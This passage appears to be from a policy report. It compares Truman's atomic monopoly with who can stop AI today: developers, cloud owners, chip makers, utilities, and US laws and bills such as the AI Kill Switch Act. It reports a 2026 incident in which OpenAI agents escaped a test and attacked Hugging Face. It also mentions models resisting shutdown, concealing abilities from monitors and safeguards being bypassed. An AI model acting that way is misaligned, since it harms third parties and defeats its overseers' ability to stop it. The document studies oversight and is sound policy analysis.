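The first reason Truman didn't use the monopoly is that he had too few bombs. In January 1946 one group of military planners assumed the United States would have 196 bombs for an attack on 17 Soviet cities, but the country ended that year with about seven. A president could increase production given time, and it did rise. But the planners also didn't know where the Soviet atomic plants were. The historian of science Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the United States had no agents on the ground in the Soviet Union. When the CIA began dropping in former Soviet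 citizens in 1949, the police arrested and shot almost all of them at once. Even a successful raid would probably have started a general war, in which the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe for a year or more. Truman couldn't have changed that quickly by giving an order.

Public opinion also held Truman back, though the evidence is mixed. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and Truman brought them home. Yet in one 1947 poll that Zaidi and Dafoe cite, a majority was willing to start an atomic war. Support for attacking the Soviet Union grew noticeably only after 1950, when the monopoly was over. Truman could in principle have ordered an atomic attack without the public's permission, but he would have needed Congress, conscripts and taxes for the war that followed.

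Truman's own aversion to the bomb is the explanation that depends most on his sole command. The evidence is good but partly indirect, coming mainly from what he told his cabinet in August 1945 and the service secretaries in July 1948. Lilienthal's notes of the 1948 meeting, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting with the President* (1948), describe Truman as "worn and grim", with none of his usual joviality. When Lilienthal mentioned the principle of civilian control, Truman interrupted to say that they were still having to fight for it. His aversion had limits, since he was still considering a third atomic attack just before Japan surrendered. But a sole commander can't overcome his own reluctance as he might a shortage of bombs. If he is reluctant, nobody else can act, though the same arrangement could have produced a war under a different president.

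The last explanation is that officials thought they had plenty of time. Groves told Congress in late 1945 that a secret Soviet programme would take 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20. Physicists such as Hans Bethe, who knew their Soviet colleagues from before the war, said about five. In September 1948 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet test would probably come in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. It came in August 1949. Gordin notes that "five years" had become a habit by then, and that people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949.

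Groves had better information than almost anyone, and it made him overestimate the American lead even more. He had secretly bought up nearly all the world's known uranium, and he knew how hard the factories had been to build. He didn't allow for how much Stalin would take from a hungry population and the industries of occupied Europe to build a bomb. Bush and James Conant, another of the government's senior scientists, had warned in September 1944 that the lead would last three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Secrecy rules kept them and other critics from debating the estimate with Groves, and Truman accepted it.

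This was the obstacle Truman could most easily have removed. He could have ordered Groves to share what he knew and asked the doubters for a rival estimate. Instead, sole command made the mistake more damaging, because one badly informed person was enough to mislead the whole government about how long its monopoly would last.

A more accurate estimate of when the Soviets would have the bomb would not by itself have settled what Truman should do. It might have made him more generous in 1946, or more willing to consider force. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* had argued in September 1945 that whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty mattered much less than whether they would be "willing and cooperative partners" when they succeeded. Stimson was probably right, but officials who thought they had twenty years could put off the question, and most did.

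### What Truman commanded, and what he didn't

Until August 1949 Truman commanded every atomic bomb in the world, but he had no control over the Soviet programme. Stopping it would have taken either Stalin's consent or a war. His failure to stop it is therefore weak evidence about whether a custodian who does have leverage over AI would use it.

A present-day *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, is in a similar position. Its managers can halt a training run or withdraw a model without anyone else's permission, much as Truman halted the atomic bombing in an afternoon, but they can't halt a competitor's training run. Each atomic programme in the 1940s had someone in charge, as each AI company does now, but in neither period has anyone been in charge of them all. The contrast between unified control in 1945 and scattered control today is therefore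 much weaker than it first looks.

When Truman stopped the atomic bombing, it stopped everywhere, because nobody else had a bomb. For four years, he alone could ensure that atomic bombs weren't used. No AI company can end the use of AI, or even of the most capable AI, by withdrawing its own models. Truman's restraint also caused little disruption, since no business or hospital relied on atomic bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe list AI's commercial value, and the fact that private companies mostly develop it, among their reasons for being careful when comparing AI with nuclear weapons.

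Truman also needed the consent of only one rival, and he led a state, which, unlike a company, can sign treaties and threaten war. But a company has a government above it, while Truman and Stalin had no higher authority over them. Command over a bomb is also more secure than command over an AI model, because a thief can copy a model's weights, and in a loss of control the model itself might resist being switched off.

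Groves's uranium purchases are a closer parallel to leverage over AI than anything Truman did with the bombs. With British help, Groves secured 97% of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. This let him withhold something the Soviet programme needed, without Stalin's consent and without a war. Gordin thinks it hampered the Soviet project significantly. It failed to stop the project because uranium turned out to be fairly common, and Soviet prospectors searched Central Asia until they had found enough. A country that loses its supply of advanced AI chips cannot replace it by prospecting and has to rebuild the long supply chain behind the chips. The people who control the choke points in that chain may have a stronger hold over AI development than Truman had over the Soviet bomb, but none of them has a president's authority to decide how to use that hold.

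## Who can physically stop AI systems today?

Nobody could switch off all AI systems, though many people could switch one off at a particular site. Developers, data-centre owners, chip makers and electricity companies each control something different that AI systems rely on, and withholding it would take effect at very different speeds. A developer can take a model offline in minutes, whereas a chip maker that stopped deliveries would have little effect on today's models for years.

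### Developers

A frontier developer can stop its own models and training runs, but not a competitor's. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) 0.6 million. The ranking is uncertain because DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

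Epoch AI estimates that these five developers together account for under half of the world's AI chips, so most chips would probably keep running if all five stopped at once. Meta and Google use some of the other chips to select advertisements and videos, and cloud customers use others. At least some of the owners of these chips could use them to train large models instead.

### Cloud and data-centre owners

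OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the machines they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Any of these cloud companies could cut off its customer in minutes by suspending the account or turning off the machines.

Owners are more concentrated than users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone has about a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI calculates that the five companies' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, so together they could now stop more of the world's AI than they could two years earlier.

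These shares don't always show who has final control over a data centre. Epoch AI points out that outside investors own part of some data centres, and that companies have pledged others as security for loans. An owner may also compete with its customer. SpaceXAI owns a large site called Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user, so one frontier developer could switch off some of another's computing. A contract presumably forbids that but wouldn't physically prevent it.

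A cloud company can stop only the AI systems running in its own data centers. A large customer that rents from several companies can move its work when one cuts it off, if the others have spare capacity.

### Where the compute is

About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are slower models.

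Epoch AI also gives a lower figure for China, just over 5% at the end of 2025. It covers only chips that Chinese companies own, and leaves out smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of China's total. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the computing that China rents from foreign clouds at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Foreign cloud companies could end that rental in minutes, but nobody outside China can easily turn off a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre.

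Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated its capacity from satellite photographs. The paper used the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much power the machines could draw, and Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. It estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each about three-quarters as powerful as an H100, and 8,000 older chips. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

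That percentage is lower in a later count, in which Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents in late November 2026. This would make Horinger about 5.5% as large. The table compares the five largest known sites with Horinger, using the power figure from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
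| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 |

The figure for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is less than a tenth of the figure for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 also provides about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt.

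### Chip makers and their suppliers

Far fewer organizations control the chip supply chain. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia's competitors design. Factories in Taiwan also do nearly all the packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Earlier in the chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

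If TSMC stopped making AI chips tomorrow, people using AI wouldn't notice at first. Chips take weeks or months to go from delivery to operation, so the world's working capacity would keep growing for a while. After that it would level off and slowly shrink as machines broke. If ASML stopped selling its machines, the effect would take longer, because chip factories could keep using the machines they had until those needed parts or servicing.

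A cut-off would therefore mainly prevent growth in AI computing power. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* shows that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At a steady rate of 2.5, about 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold would have been sold in the past year (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). A chip embargo couldn't reach the chips already sold, and most of their computing power would be in nearly new machines.

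American export controls on China are the best available test of this kind of leverage. They restrict both advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

That gap could widen even though Huawei is overcoming one of its biggest shortages, high-bandwidth memory. AI processors need this fast, scarce memory right beside them, and Chinese factories are learning to make more of it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to have about an eleventh as much usable memory as Nvidia by 2028, up from a seventy-third in 2026. But it also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from nearly three times. Huawei would then have about 1% of Nvidia's total computing output. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of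 memory, it would reach only about 11%.

The controls have left China with much less compute, but Chinese developers are still competitive. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) places China at the global frontier of AI models, citing GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 among a series of strong recent models. So a choke point can leave a country with far fewer chips without stopping it from training advanced AI.

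A supplier can also give up this leverage quickly by selling chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than its own chipmakers could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Withholding chips is also expensive for everyone, because the same Taiwanese factories supply phones, cars and much else.

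### Electricity suppliers and grid operators

An electricity company can disconnect a data centre in seconds, although batteries and generators may keep the machines on until the fuel runs out. Satellite photographs of Horinger, for example, show backup generators beside the buildings.

Some owners generate power on site, which makes them harder to cut off. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI's researchers used permits for natural gas turbines to help estimate how much computing a site could support, which suggests that some sites produce at least part of their own electricity. If so, the gas supplier has some of the leverage that a utility would otherwise have.

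Cutting off electricity is an imprecise way to stop AI. The utility can't tell which model is running on which machine, and cutting power to stop a dangerous training run may also stop a hospital's software in the same building. Suddenly removing a gigawatt of demand could also disturb the grid, so an operator would prefer to do it in stages. Each utility or grid operator covers only its own area, and American data centres are spread across many of these areas, with large sites in Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa.

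### People running open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough compute can run the model. Models released this way, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, are called *open-weight*. Each person running a copy can turn it off at once, but the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. A website that hosts the weights can delete them, which stops new downloads from that site but doesn't affect existing copies.

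Some useful models need very little hardware. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), achieved results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 64 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single H100 GPU. An electric utility would have trouble finding one such machine in an office, let alone thousands of them.

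Cloud companies could still shut down many copies of open-weight models, because they host them for customers. They could also refuse to rent out the large clusters needed to train new ones. But they couldn't stop someone who already has the weights and a suitable computer from running the model.

### Stopping one model in one data centre

Suppose Anthropic serves a model from Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana. Each of the following could stop it there alone:

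- Anthropic, by taking the model offline.
- Amazon, by suspending Anthropic's account or turning off the machines.
- The people who run the building, by shutting off the power or the cooling. The Google accident in the Netherlands suggests that losing the cooling would force a shutdown within a few hours.
- The electricity supplier or grid operator, by disconnecting the site and waiting for its backup power to run out.
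- Police or soldiers, by entering the building, whether or not the law allows it.

The companies that connect the data center to the internet could also make the model unreachable if they all cut their lines, but it would keep running inside. TSMC and ASML can't stop the model because the chips are already installed.

The list is long because the model needs all these things at once, so losing any one of them would stop it. If five holders each had an independent one-in-ten chance of deciding to act, the chance that at least one stopped the model would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

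But most of them could stop only the copies in New Carlisle. Anthropic also rents computing capacity from Google and SpaceX and could move users' requests to other data centers. Only Anthropic could withdraw every authorized copy of the model, and even it couldn't reach a stolen one.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

A developer can stop a model quickly only if it knows something is wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

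Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents were responsible, without knowing whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, apparently unaware that the agents were its own models. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI was investigating a related problem on 19 July and began revoking the affected credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials too, and Hugging Face replied that it already had. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were dealing with the same incident.

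OpenAI did not recognise its part in the attack until eleven days after it began, a week after it had ended. The company confirmed its part publicly on 21 July, but its president, Greg Brockman, said soon afterwards that it was still trying to understand everything that had happened (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI still had questions to answer.

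It is less clear who stopped the attack. Hugging Face revoked the credentials, which cut off access on its side, but it couldn't turn off OpenAI's models. OpenAI could have turned them off at any time, but it didn't know they were attacking anyone.

No outside body, whatever its legal powers, could have ordered OpenAI specifically to stop in time, because nobody had yet traced the attack to OpenAI. A regulator that knew only what Hugging Face knew during those days would have had to order every plausible developer to halt its agents at once. The incident is evidence that legal authority is not enough, because the company best placed to stop a model may be among the last to learn that it should.

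### Stopping frontier training everywhere

The developers could stop all frontier training only if every one of them agreed. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI counts the leading Chinese labs as globally competitive despite their smaller resources, so at least DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Zhipu (which makes GLM) would also have to agree. If each of these ten companies independently had a 90% chance of stopping, the chance that all ten stopped would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰). In practice, their decisions would affect one another, and one company's refusal could persuade others to continue.

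Even if all ten stopped, someone else could start. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. By that measure, Horinger could probably run about two. Training a frontier model now takes much more computing power than training GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so only some AI data centres are large enough to matter. Their number grows as more owners build sites on that scale.

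Stopping AI systems through the owners of the machines would take more than the five hyperscalers, which could together switch off 71% of the world's AI compute. The rest includes Colossus 2, the largest site, along with CoreWeave's data centres and those in China. Everlyn and colleagues count more than 1,000 data centres in China, run by more than 60 operators. Many of these centres probably do ordinary computing, but someone would have to establish which ones could train a large model.

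TSMC comes closest to being able to stop AI systems by itself, but not quickly enough. It could cut off almost all new leading chips, yet developers could keep training for years on the chips they have, and Huawei would keep producing its own. Cutting off electricity would work much faster, but a large number of utilities and grid operators in many countries would have to act, and backup generators and on-site turbines would have to be shut down too.

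Governments are the smallest group that can physically stop AI systems. About 82% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and China, and all ten developers are based in one or the other. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, the 18% outside both countries would be about 3.6 million, or twice what OpenAI was using. American companies own some of that compute, so the US government might be able to shut it down through them.

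Any such effort would also need a way to find the sites and check that they had stopped. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Cottier and Bye had to infer that buildings at Horinger were in use from signs such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the coloured blur of moving fans. Those signs can show that a building's machines are running, but satellite images can't show whether the machines are training a new model or answering questions with an old one.

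## Can any government legally order AI developers to halt?

Several governments can already order a developer to stop offering a model, but none of the laws they would use clearly covers an order to stop training one. In June 2026 the United States took two of the world's most capable models offline under an export law that Congress wrote for other purposes. The European Union can make a company withdraw a model from the European market, and China can suspend an AI service offered to its public. Members of Congress have proposed broader powers, but as of late November 2026 their bills were still in committee.

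### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

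The Commerce Department didn't publish its legal reasoning, but it probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover technical information as well as goods, and they treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It sent Nvidia one in August 2022 to restrict sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

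The government's case is weak on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A model's weights are plainly technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when someone in another country types a question. Export law has not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to remote access. The government could argue that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, such as those that help someone build a cyberweapon. But that argument would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

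David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power. Anthropic replied that the tester had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models shared. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and users got the models back the next day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

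The order worked quickly mainly because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. A company that could might have kept serving Americans, and it could have gone on training new models with American staff. Export law also generally exempts software that anyone can download, so it would do little about an open-weight model after release. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) also argues that even if the order was justified, officials had to improvise it from powers designed for other things, and the company got no due process.

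### What the emergency statutes allow

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, is the fullest survey of the alternatives. It concludes that a president could use existing laws to set up parts of a licensing system for the most powerful AI, but not the whole system.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president must first declare an emergency that arises largely outside the United States. An order under this law could stop an American developer from selling subscriptions abroad, or a foreign one from selling them in America. It would be harder to use against an American company that trains a model in Texas for American customers. The law also exempts "information" and "informational materials", and lawyers don't know whether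 a court would include model weights.

The Defense Production Act, passed during the Korean War, lets the president direct industry for national defence. In theory, the government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, or order the others to put different work first. According to the memorandum, this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used other parts of the Act to increase production of masks and ventilators. The Act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, as it did in 2019 for six years.

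Lawyers disagree about what the Act allows even when the government only wants information. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests, under an order that President Trump later rescinded. According to the memorandum, the public arguments against that use are legally dubious. But Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the Act would let a president force companies to submit models for testing, and they recommend a voluntary system. If they are right, a president who tried to use the Act to halt a model would have an even weaker legal case.

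The Defense Production Act may be more useful to companies that want to slow down together. Competitors who agree to limit their output risk an antitrust suit, but Section 708 of the Act gives them a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. The memorandum suggests that such an agreement could pause training runs or set how quickly they grow.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to letting the US president shut down data centres. In a war or national emergency, it lets the president close or seize any device that emits radio waves between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and could serve as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Computers emit radio waves, so a broad reading might cover a data centre. But no president has used the power this way, and Ball and Frazier expect courts to reject such a broad reading.

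The Federal Power Act gives the secretary of energy emergency powers over the electricity system, including orders to generate or deliver power during a shortage. After an attack on the grid, the secretary can also order measures to protect it. These powers exist to keep the grid running, so they might justify disconnecting a data centre that endangered the supply, but they are poorly suited to an AI system that threatens people but not the grid.

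The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has reached several settlements that required companies to destroy models built with illegally collected data. But it has to bring such cases one at a time and has shown little interest in policing catastrophic risks.

These legal weaknesses may matter less than they seem to in a short emergency, because a company that receives a legally doubtful order from the president might obey first and sue later. Anthropic's models were unavailable for more than two weeks while lawyers argued about whether the government could force this. A halt lasting months would need a law that could survive in court.

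### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Earlier in 2026, the government and Anthropic had fought over whether a company could refuse government demands. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop those restrictions, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

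Anthropic sued over the designation and won a preliminary victory in a federal court in California on 26 March, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. It was still fighting the designation in June. Rozenshtein considers the designation legally dubious but the export order at least plausible.

Anthropic was free to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and the government could stop buying from the company, but neither could settle the dispute by giving an order. Unlike the Army in 1945, an AI company is not under the president's command. It sets its own terms of use, has its own customers and can go to court.

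The dispute also damaged trust in the June order. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Officials may have had good technical reasons for the order, but a company that has just fought the government in court will suspect that the next order is a punishment, and so will some of the public.

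### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it or shut it down. The secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Companies would also have to keep the technical ability to do these things. No current law guarantees that they can, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI pointed out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

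The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The agency would review these definitions every year and could change them.

The secretary could give an order only after deciding that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

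- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of the four grounds for an order require no deaths or damage, so the secretary could act before a disaster. The last is very broad because AI systems often do things their developers didn't intend, so a secretary who wanted a reason to act could probably find one. The main safeguard is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

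A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, so a shutdown would be reversible.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. At the maximum rate, a company whose model earned $500 million a year would lose that much in 25 days. A company whose model earned more than $7.3 billion a year could in principle pay the daily fine and carry on, though the government could still ask a court to order it to stop.

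Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the bill probably wouldn't have covered that attack. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased. Lieu had apparently written the bill with other dangers in mind, since the copy on his website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

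The bill's reporting deadline is also loose, since a company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were responsible for the attack. If the bill had been law and had covered the attack, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to report it, 26 days after the attack began.

Rep. Ted Lieu's bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-ranking post.

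### Should officials or a judge decide?

A second bill would let officials act before an incident. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. It would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. It covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the developer sells it, so it could apply to both a training run and an unreleased model.

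The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

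A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. An order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer evade it, which could include a cloud company that kept the model running.

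The FRONTIER Act would become the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder to repeat the June export order on those grounds. If Congress passed both bills, it might also be unclear whether the secretary of homeland security could still use the kill switch in such a case.

In September the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. One obstacle is a clause that would stop states from passing their own rules on catastrophic AI risks. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not yet released the text.

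Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would require a judge's approval before the government could block a model's release or use (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). The government would have to show a court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

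These numbers are almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but that act would let the secretary stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would let the model stay in use until a judge agreed to stop it. Outside evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have up to 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, and the case would still have to go to court.

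*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. The June order supports this view, since the Commerce Department needed only a letter. The draft is also narrower than what Anthropic asked for in June, when it wanted governments to be able to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. By October the risk had to be imminent. A developer could know for months that a model was dangerous without being able to show when the harm would come.

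Anthropic has a reason to prefer a judge. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in June for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and days later the company received an unexplained order from a government it was suing. It also has a commercial interest in making its models hard to block, and both motives may have shaped the draft. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic called the passage that would override some state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That change would not by itself affect the court's role.

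OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 would give the government less power than either bill. A federal testing centre would have to examine each new model before release, but it couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up.

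### A power to block training

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlining legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and pacing. Under this legislation, the government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

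This would close a gap in most of the other proposals. A law that covers only released models can't stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally, or stop a thief from copying the weights before release.

Evidence for halting a model's development is harder to get than evidence for withdrawing a released model, because officials can't yet point to anything the finished model has done. They would have to rely on tests of earlier models and of partly trained versions, which is presumably one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside the companies. A requirement to prove an imminent risk, like the one in Anthropic's October draft, would be very hard to meet at that stage.

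Amodei calls his proposals an early outline. He opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

### What six companies promised

While these proposals waited, President Trump chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

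1. Internal controls to monitor what the models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee all of this.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They did not promise to halt anything, and the accord gives the government no new power. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later, and Amodei called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

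Better controls might have alerted OpenAI sooner to its part in the Hugging Face attack. But the accord's signatories don't include the cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, or any Chinese developer. Any signatory could also ignore the accord without breaking the law.

### Europe, Britain and China

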